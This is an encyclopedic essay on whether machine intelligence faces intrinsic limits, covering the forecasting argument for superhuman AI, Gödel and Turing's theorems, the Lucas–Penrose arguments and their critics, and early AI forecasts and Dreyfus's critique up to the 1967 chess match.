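# Whether machine intelligence has intrinsic limits: the arguments, the research spending and the capability gains from 1936 to 2026

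## The claim, and what would count as an intrinsic limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can perceive, reason, learn and act. Many of its researchers have hoped from the start to build a machine as versatile as a person, and mathematicians, philosophers and some computer scientists have argued for about as long that no such machine can exist. The dispute matters to forecasting because people in the field often argue that we should expect machines to pass the human level. Their reasons are that machines are improving fast, companies keep spending more on improving them, and nobody has found a barrier that would stop them at that level.

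An algorithm is a list of exact steps, such as those for long division, that a clerk or a machine can follow without understanding them. Programmers once wrote most AI systems as rules they had worked out themselves, but most systems now contain a neural network instead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's leading textbook, explains neural networks in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews. A neural network is in effect a circuit with many layers. The first layer receives numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each layer computes new numbers from those it receives. The final numbers represent a guess, such as "Dalmatian" or "bowl of cherries". Training adjusts the strengths of the connections over many examples until the guesses are right. The network may then also guess correctly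 on pictures that were not in its training examples. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A neural network is still an algorithm, because a computer runs it step by step, so any theorem about all algorithms applies to it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people across virtually all of them. The idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints his definition. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a strict version of it,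 in which a machine qualifies only if it far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain.

### The argument

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine capabilities are rising quickly.
2. Spending on AI research is rising.
3. Nobody knows of an intrinsic limit on machine intelligence at or below the human level.
4. So people should expect machines to exceed human abilities.

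An intrinsic limit is a bound on what any machine could do, whatever its design, funding or training data. The third premise concerns human knowledge, namely that people have looked for such a limit and not found one. How much that counts for depends on how hard they have looked. People who make the argument often switch between this premise and two related claims, one weaker and one stronger. The weaker claim is that researchers should avoid assuming upper limits. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, told the Future of Life Institute this because he did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be. It is advice about how to do research, and someone who suspected that a limit existed could still follow it. The stronger claim is that no limit exists, which the argument does not need.

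The conclusion is also looser than it seems, because "exceed human abilities" could mean a lead in many important fields or a lead in all of them. On the strict definition of superintelligence, the claim fails if people keep the lead in even one activity. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further and argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing, since intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019) that chimpanzees probably beat people at recalling sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees either. That seems a fair reply, though it is still hard in practice to say which abilities a forecast is about. Russell expects the first AGI systems to be very uneven. He told Ford that a machine able to read at all could read every book ever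 written, so it would know more than people while perhaps lagging badly in other abilities.

### Early statements of the claim

The pieces of the argument appear together in *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article that Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published in The Independent on 1 May. Prompted by the film *Transcendence*, they wrote that AI research was progressing rapidly, attributed recent products to an arms race fed by "unprecedented investments", and stated that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved".

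Their reason for this last claim was that a human brain is an arrangement of particles that performs computations, and no law of physics forbids other arrangements that perform more advanced ones. If intelligence is a matter of computation, this is hard to fault as an argument about what could exist. Some critics deny that intelligence is a matter of computation, and the article does not answer them. The argument also does not show that engineers will find the better arrangement, since physics permits many objects that nobody knows how to build.

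Russell made a similar point on a slide for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He wrote that AI researchers believe they can succeed, and that success is "limited only by ingenuity and physics". On other slides, he wrote that progress is accelerating and an industry arms race is under way. He also wrote that few AI researchers believe superintelligence is imminent. The slides are undated, but Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on a public lecture with the same title that Russell had recently given in Cambridge.

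The closest match in Russell's writing of those years to the claim that few researchers believe in a *limit* is in the 2019 article. In it he attacked a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, which had described a race of superhuman robots as not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He added that the report offered no evidence, and asked what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

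This evidence is weaker than it appears. Russell was giving his impression of what colleagues had said in public, and he had not done a count. Researchers may also keep quiet about a doubt that would make their own field look hopeless. The AI100 sentence, which is qualified by "probably" and refers to robots from the movies, is also much vaguer than the doctrine Russell drew from it. A better way to find out how many researchers believe in a limit is to ask them directly, as surveys since 2006 have tried to do.

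### The 2024 statement in *Science*

Ten years after the newspaper article, a much larger group made the claim in a leading scientific journal. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wrote that "no fundamental reason" exists why progress in AI should slow down or stop once machines reach the human level. The 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, as well as Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They support the sentence with a handful of observations:

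- AI has already passed people in narrow domains, such as strategy games and predicting how proteins fold.
- AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and communicate at higher bandwidth.
- Developers can scale the systems up to use immense amounts of computation.
- Developers can copy them by the millions.

The narrow victories are evidence that machine ability does not naturally stop at the human level, at least in those domains. Speed, knowledge, scale and copying matter near the human level. A machine that reasoned only as well as a person, but faster and in a million copies, would already outdo people at a lot of work. None of this is a proof, nor is it presented as one. The step from narrow domains to general ability is the weakest. As Russell had told Ford in 2018, AlphaZero, which taught itself superhuman chess and Go, worked only on two-player games with known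 rules and every piece in view. Victories in such games are weak evidence about tasks where the rules are unknown and much of the situation is hidden.

Bengio and colleagues argue separately that AI is advancing quickly. They estimate that investment in training the most advanced models was growing by a factor of 3 a year, the cost-effectiveness of chips by 1.4 and the efficiency of training algorithms by 2.5. If the three multiply, the effective resources behind the largest training runs were growing about tenfold a year. But they also write that current systems lack important capabilities and that nobody knows how long these will take to develop. They ask readers to take seriously the *possibility* that AI will outperform people across many critical domains within the current decade or the next.

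### Possibility and speed

The absence of a known limit bears on whether machines can exceed people at all. Rising capabilities and rising spending bear mainly on when. A forecast for a particular year needs both, and a little arithmetic shows how they combine:

P(machines exceed people by year T) = P(it is possible) × P(it happens by T, if it is possible)

A researcher can reject the idea of an intrinsic limit almost completely and still think human-level AI unlikely by a given date. To use invented numbers, if she is 95% sure that it is possible and gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 if so, her forecast for 2040 is 19%. When Ford asked his interviewees for the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of existing, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks 2200. Both named a year, though their answers were some 170 years apart. Andrew Ng's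 well-known remark that worrying about superintelligent AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars is also about how far off such AI is, and Russell treats it separately from the claim that such AI is impossible.

Spending may not speed up progress in any simple way, either. In 2018 Russell thought AGI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, including ways for machines to understand language well enough to reason from it and to plan over long stretches of time. He told Ford that these had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines, so he declined to predict when they would come. He still expected such breakthroughs fairly often, because so much money and so many clever people had come into the field. He later told CNN (2023) that most people in the field believed LLMs were part of the solution to general-purpose AI. Companies had built LLMs largely with bigger datasets and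 faster machines, so he may have underrated how far scale alone would go, which would support his reluctance to give dates.

Russell's favourite warning against the word "never" comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". By Russell's account, Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction about sixteen hours later. Russell used the story again in his slides *Provably Beneficial AI* to answer people who think superhuman AI will never happen. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong to say "never", but not that such experts usually are, because nobody tells stories about the people who correctly said "never" about perpetual motion.

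Possibility and speed are not entirely separate questions, because fast progress is some evidence about what is possible. Russell told Goldman Sachs that when problems that had resisted sixty years of effort start to be solved, people begin to think the remaining ones might be solved too. This evidence is weak, since the problems solved first may well be the easier ones.

Even people who see no barrier in principle disagree widely about how fast machine intelligence will advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible between now and 2030, and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely.

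### Three kinds of limit

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "limit" for at least three things. An intrinsic limit applies to every design, whoever builds it and whatever they spend. For example, no vehicle can outrun light. A limit of a method applies to one kind of system, and another design may escape it. A propeller aircraft cannot reach the Moon because a propeller needs air to push against, but a rocket can. A practical limit comes from a shortage of money, energy, materials or time, and more of the same resource can lift it. Passengers could cross the Atlantic faster than sound until 2003, when the airlines retired Concorde because it was no longer profitable.

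AlphaZero's inability to play poker illustrates the limit of a method. Its algorithm required full knowledge of the position, and a poker player cannot see the other players' hands. Libratus, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from different algorithms, played poker extremely well, so AlphaZero's failure did not show that machines in general cannot handle hidden cards.

Practical limits dominate current forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the computing power behind the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 before reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, computing power came up in 11 interviews as a possible constraint on autonomous AI research. Some researchers regarded it as an engineering problem that scaling would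 solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Both groups were discussing how fast and how far AI could run on the available hardware, and a shortage of chips is not evidence that a machine with enough of them would stop at the human level.

### Four tests for a claimed limit

A claimed limit can be perfectly real and still leave the argument standing. Four questions help to tell.

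In mathematics and computer science, establishing an impossibility means proving it from stated assumptions, then checking those assumptions against real machines. Without a proof, a claimed limit should at least be supported by evidence that would look different if the limit did not exist. In one essay, the AI researcher François Chollet claimed to show that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve their own design, is impossible. He argued, among other things, that intelligence has hard limits, since extraordinarily intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and that machines cannot keep improving themselves, since people do not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some of the essay's criticism valuable but saw nothing close to a demonstration of impossibility, and he offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples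 to the claim about achievement.

One test of a proposed limit is whether it binds machines but not people. If it binds both, machines may still surpass people. Chess has too many possible games for any player to follow every line of play to the end. That limit applied to both Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, so it did not prevent the machine from winning. The exception is a task that people already do as well as it can be done. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will ever do better than draw against her. A shared limit could therefore support a cap at the human level, but anyone who proposes one has to show that people have reached it.

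A proposed limit also has to be placed relative to the human level, either below it or at it. Russell lists as a bad argument the claim that no physical quantity can be infinite, that intelligence is no exception, and that fears of superintelligence are therefore overblown. The first two steps may be true, but they show only that a ceiling exists and give no reason to think it is anywhere near the human brain. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers the position that human general intelligence is roughly the upper bound for machines too, and observes that this will become harder to defend as machines overtake people in one domain after another.

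A limit is not intrinsic if another design can avoid it. Russell told Ford that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could never build a factory, because nobody has billions of past factories to use as examples. He concluded that the job needs a different type of AI, one that has knowledge of the world and makes plans. Most claimed limits leave open the possibility that a different design would succeed. A theorem about every possible algorithm would rule that out, and logicians proved the first such theorems in the 1930s.

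## Turing, Gödel and the logical argument against machine minds, from 1936

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing asked whether there are mathematical questions that no algorithm can answer. To answer this, he needed an exact definition of an algorithm, so he described an idealised computer, the Turing machine. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed, finite table of instructions. He modelled it on a human clerk doing sums. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) later described such a clerk as someone who must follow a book of rules exactly and has an unlimited supply of paper.

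The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a clerk following rules could. Nobody can prove it, because "following rules" is an informal idea, but the exact definitions logicians have tried all pick out the same set of problems. The thesis leaves open whether everything a mind does is rule-following, and whether a computer could simulate the brain as a physical system.

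A table of instructions is a string of symbols, so one machine can read another's table from a tape and carry it out. Turing called a machine that can do this for any table a universal machine. He concluded that, speed and memory aside, all digital computers are equivalent, so nobody needs to design a new one for each job. If a program for thinking exists, an ordinary computer with enough memory could run it. If no Turing machine can do some task, no digital computer can do it either, including one running a neural network.

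### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Turing's work of 1936 led to a proof that no program can always tell which is which. In modern form it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
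3. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H must have output "runs forever", which was wrong. If D loops, H must have output "halts", which was also wrong.
4. H was supposed never to be wrong, so there is no such program.

This limit is intrinsic to digital computers, so no amount of money or cleverness will remove it. But the proof rules out only a program that is right about every case, and a program could still be right about nearly all the cases anyone cares about. Turing also pointed out that a question one machine cannot answer may be easy for another.

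### Gödel's theorem

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had published a closely related result in 1931. It concerns formal systems, in which mathematicians derive theorems from fixed axioms by rules so exact that a machine could check every step. The theorem applies to a system F if:

- F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A machine could list all of F's theorems, given unlimited time.
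- F contains basic arithmetic, roughly the adding and multiplying of whole numbers.

Every such system F leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. Gödel showed this by giving each formula and proof a code number, which turns facts about proofs into facts about numbers. He then built an arithmetical sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. If F proved G(F), the existence of that proof would be a checkable fact about numbers, so F could also prove that fact and therefore the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

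The Stanford logician Feferman explains in his review *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that Gödel had to assume something slightly stronger than consistency to show that F cannot prove the *negation* of G(F) either. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove, assuming only that F is consistent.

The halting problem leads to a similar conclusion. If a formal system could prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts" and no false ones, we could find out whether any program halts by running it while listing the system's theorems. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never halts would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so any formal system that proves no false statements of this form must fail to prove some true ones.

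Gödel's second theorem shows that if F is consistent, F cannot prove its own consistency. F can still prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". Much of the argument about minds and machines is about whether people can establish for themselves that F is consistent.

### Turing's answers to his critics

In his 1950 paper, Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He then discussed nine objections, including what he called the mathematical objection, which holds that theorems like Gödel's and his own prove that machines have a limitation the human intellect does not.

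Turing accepted that, by the theorems, any machine in the imitation game will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all, however long it has. But he wrote that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one, and that a person who outwits one machine has beaten only that machine, while another might be cleverer.

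Another objection came from Ada Lovelace, who in 1842 had described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing thought this fairly reflected the evidence she had. But he pointed out that the Engine was designed as a universal machine, so with enough memory and speed it could have mimicked any digital machine that originates things, if any exist. He added that machines surprised him all the time, because knowing a rule does not mean knowing all its consequences.

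Turing's better answer was to propose machines that learn. He suggested writing a simple program for a child's mind, rather than one for an adult's, and then teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine. Developers of neural networks are in much the same position today, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine does only what somebody knew how to tell it.

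The argument from informality holds that humans are not machines because no rulebook covers everything a person might have to do. For example, a rule that drivers stop at red and go at green doesn't tell them what to do if both lights come on together. Turing agreed that no rulebook is complete, but he distinguished rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature that govern their bodies. People could lack a complete set of rules and still obey a complete set of laws.

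Failing to find such laws would not show that none exist. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict what it would return for a new number. An intrinsic limit on machine intelligence might also be hard to find, so the same caution applies to the third premise of the forecasting argument.

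### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought Turing had let the mathematical objection off too lightly. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. His argument runs:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. Written on paper, these are the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the statements that the machine can produce as true are the system's theorems.
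2. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not answer the argument, because it makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence of its own. Building in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever does not help either, because the routine is itself a finite rule, and Gödel's method also works on the enlarged system.

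Lucas also answered Turing's point that a person can beat only one machine at a time. He wrote that he was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior. He argued that the mechanist has to name one particular machine that can do everything a mind can, and that for any machine named, he could find something a mind can do that the machine can't.

Lucas allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he admitted that the question they fail on is niggling, even trivial. He also allowed that engineers might one day build something out of valves and relays so complicated that it had a mind of its own, though he would no longer call it a machine. These concessions make the argument much less useful to anyone who doubts that machines will exceed human abilities. Even if every step is sound, it sets only a very small limit on systems that run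 programs.

### Can people see that the sentence is true?

Most critics have attacked the third premise. F can itself prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. To do better than F, a person has to know that F is consistent. But if F captures the person's own reasoning, Gödel's second theorem implies that this reasoning cannot prove F's consistency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had both raised this difficulty before Lucas published. Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument does not apply to it.

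Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, whereas someone who reasoned by an inconsistent system would be willing to assert anything. He also held that people must assume their own consistency in order to think. Even if they must, the assumption does not make them consistent. Human reasoning could also contain a contradiction that no one has noticed. Lucas himself mentioned the early, informal theory of sets, which seemed like common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from it.

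He later pointed to Gerhard Gentzen's proof that elementary arithmetic is consistent. The proof used methods from outside arithmetic, and those methods must also be consistent. People can examine arithmetic from outside, but it is not clear that they can do the same for all of their own reasoning.

Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that one must understand a system before constructing its Gödel sentence. If human reasoning is an algorithm, it may be too complex for any human to understand. Lucas would then have shown only that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability or one does and people cannot understand its specification. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. They could help write down the Gödel sentence, which is mechanical once someone has the program. But they would also have to show that the program is consistent, and it is hard to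 see how they could do this for a program as complicated as a brain.

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's case looked like a logical conjuring-trick, though he did not defend mechanism. His reply applies a similar argument to Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he stays silent to remain consistent, the sentence is true but he cannot say so. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, and a computer can print it, yet few people would conclude that Lucas's mind is of a different kind from everyone else's. The parallel is inexact because the sentence is in English rather than arithmetic, but it shows that people, like machines, can be unable to consistently assert a true sentence about themselves.

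### Machines that make mistakes

Turing's theorem implies that any machine must fail on some questions, either by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. A machine that is allowed to be wrong can answer every question. Human mathematicians are also wrong fairly often, even in print. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one found the error in it until 1890.

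Lucas held that a fallible machine that corrects itself still follows definite rules, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too. This conclusion seems hasty. The theorem applies only to systems whose theorems a machine could list. A self-correcting machine prints claims and later withdraws some of them, and an observer can never be sure which ones will last. The claims it never withdraws need not form a list that any program could print. If they do not, the theorem as it stands does not apply to them. Such a machine is also a more realistic model of a mathematician than one that never errs.

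David Boyer made a more mundane objection in 1983. Any one person's output is finite, so a machine could in principle store and reproduce all of it. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a living person *could* do, including things the person never does. That position is coherent, but it makes the argument about an idealised mathematician who never dies, while forecasts of AI compare machines with actual people.

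### Penrose's versions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) made a case much like Lucas's but began from Turing's theorem. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) was longer and more careful. Its basic proof starts by numbering all the programs that take one input as C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Let A be a sound procedure for showing that programs run forever, meaning that A takes two numbers, q and n, and halts only if C_q never halts on input n. Running A with the same number for both q and n is a computation with one input, so it is somewhere on the list, say as C_k. On input k, A and C_k are then the same computation. If it halted, the soundness of A would imply that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So it never halts, and anyone who knows that A is sound knows this too, but A cannot prove it.

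Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. His critics mostly accept this. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, wrote that a believer in AI should expect it, because if human reasoning is a sound formal system, people will be unable to tell that the system is sound. Penrose had tried to rule this out by arguing that people could check the system's axioms and rules one at a time and see that each was valid. Chalmers answered that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network, which does not divide neatly into axioms and rules. One can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the program.

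Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, said he had meant to show only that an unknowable algorithm was far-fetched, not that it was logically impossible. He doubted that natural selection could have produced one, since advanced mathematics did not help our remote ancestors. He thought evolution had favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But a general ability that evolved for other purposes could equally be computational, so the evolutionary argument does not seem to support his view.

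Penrose complained that nearly everyone had missed his main new argument, which comes towards the end of the third chapter of his 1994 book. Chalmers's summary runs roughly as follows. Suppose that a system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, but I have just worked out its truth using only F′. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture all my reasoning.

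Chalmers took this version much more seriously, because it does not require anyone to inspect F. He traced the flaw to the premise "I know that my reasoning is sound". Adapting a result of the logician Martin Löb, at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough, he built a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". A reasoner who is certain of being consistent can argue that believing G would lead to a contradiction, and conclude "I do not believe G". But G states exactly that, so the reasoner now believes G and has become inconsistent. This argument does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concluded that certainty about one's own soundness is enough to produce the contradiction, so Penrose was wrong to blame the supposition that the mind is a formal system.

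Penrose answered that the problem disappears if the reasoner's claims are limited to statements that some particular computation never halts. Chalmers's sentence need not be of that kind, and a reasoner limited in this way can trust itself without contradiction. This reply may not save Penrose's argument. Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that it seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. He found that the usual ways of restricting these notions either break Penrose's reasoning or require further assumptions.

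Penrose held that mathematicians' mistakes are correctable and that there is an ideal standard to correct them against. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be undermined. But Chalmers noted that the argument gets its force from the outer limits of mathematical reasoning, where people keep adding Gödel sentences to ever larger systems, and that people could be unsure of their reasoning there while trusting all the mathematics that physicists use.

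Feferman agreed with Penrose's conclusion and thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but in his review he found that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen that view. He also listed many technical errors, several of which came from confusing consistency with the stronger condition that Gödel used. Penrose accepted the corrections and said that they did not affect his main argument. Feferman had said much the same, but added that the merits of that argument were a separate question.

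### Non-computable physics

Penrose argued that if mathematicians do something that no computer can, and their brains obey physical laws, then some physical process must be beyond computation. He thought known physics contained no such process, so he proposed that a future theory joining quantum mechanics with gravity would include one, and that brains use this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

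Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for such quantum effects to be easy to find there. He added that Penrose himself treated the firing of nerve cells as an ordinary classical process. Chalmers thought that a reader who rejects the Gödelian argument has little reason left to accept Penrose's physics. If Penrose were entirely right, he would have found a limit on digital computers, but engineers might get round it by building a device that uses the same physical process as the brain.

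### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel himself claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or certain mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not rule it out, and neither Lucas nor Penrose has produced a proof of the first that logicians generally accept.

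The limits on formal systems and programs are mathematically proven, and they would apply to a superintelligence running on a digital computer. Nobody has proved that people are exempt. If people are subject to the same limits, the theorems give no reason for machines to stop at the human level. Even if people are exempt, a machine could surpass them at almost everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence.

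## Predicted and proved failures of early AI, 1957–1990

The theorems of Gödel and Turing did little to discourage the people writing the first AI programs. By 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Their approach, now known as symbolic AI, was to represent a problem in symbols and write rules for manipulating them. Several of the field's founders expected AI to reach human level within decades, and people still cite their forecasts as a reason to distrust new ones.

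### The forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the research funder Open Philanthropy Project, traced many of these forecasts to their original sources. He found over-optimism between 1956 and about 1973, but also found that later accounts had exaggerated it considerably.

In a 1957 talk Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected the range of problems they could handle to match that of the human mind "in a visible future". He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field, said in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's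 realm". Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. He defined the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, and by 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other well-known quotations are weaker evidence. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant a machine with human-level general intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists good reasons to doubt the reporter, who also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

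Many people at the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. No such machine existed by 2022, as the 42% had predicted.

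Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late. The larger forecasts may also come true much later than predicted. The failures are a good reason to distrust dates from enthusiastic researchers, but they are not evidence of an intrinsic limit.

### Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought early AI had a more fundamental problem than timing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that work on game playing, problem solving and machine translation had succeeded quickly on easy cases and then stalled. For example, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right word.

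Dreyfus also attacked an early version of the forecasting argument's third premise. In a 1963 anthology, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had written that there was no reason to suppose programs would never reach human intelligence, because nobody had produced any evidence, argument or proof of an "insurmountable hurdle". Dreyfus replied that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have said the same about turning lead into gold. The alchemist would have been right. As Dreyfus noted, people did eventually get gold from lead, but only by working on the atomic nucleus. Researchers can likewise be correct that nothing forbids their goal and still be using a method that will never reach it.

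His own account of the difficulty began with chess. A human player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, and only then "counts out" the possible moves and replies. She notices an undefended rook without checking every piece. The programs of the time could only count out, using rules of thumb called heuristics to reduce the number of moves they considered.

Everyday problems seemed worse to him, because nobody can list in advance the facts that might matter. A bettor at the races usually goes by a horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one with a fixed list would sometimes leave out a fact that did.

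Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, set out four assumptions that he thought kept researchers optimistic in spite of their results:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express everything that anyone can understand.
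- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each independent of the others and of any particular situation.

He thought neurophysiology had already undermined the first. He argued that the others were hypotheses that researchers treated as axioms. The epistemological assumption matters most here, because a program might match human results without copying the brain or the mind if suitable rules exist.

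Dreyfus denied that they do, because he thought that skill consists of knowing *how* to do something, which people cannot fully turn into knowing *that* something is so. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to state the rules for it, and reciting those rules would not keep a beginner upright. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that people have this know-how because they have bodies, which they use to cope with their surroundings before they analyse them. But he saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an intelligent artificial agent with a body, if its parts were enough like human ones, so the limit he proposed applied to digital computers and not to every possible machine.

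Even that was probably too broad. Turing had already distinguished the rules that people can state from the laws that govern their bodies, and a computer might simulate those laws without anyone knowing the rules. Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that a program could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that it would not be a heuristic program. If such a network learns to recognise faces, a digital computer is recognising them without anyone having written down the rules. Muehlhauser observes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running symbolic AI. Muehlhauser judges the 1965 critique of symbolic AI largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and this seems fair.

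Many AI researchers were furious. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), by Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, was the longest reply. Papert complained that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. He also objected that Dreyfus compared machines with a superhuman person, since human bettors miss the horse's allergy too. Another of his complaints has held up especially well. He said Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity could do.

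### The chess match of 1967

In his 1965 paper Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

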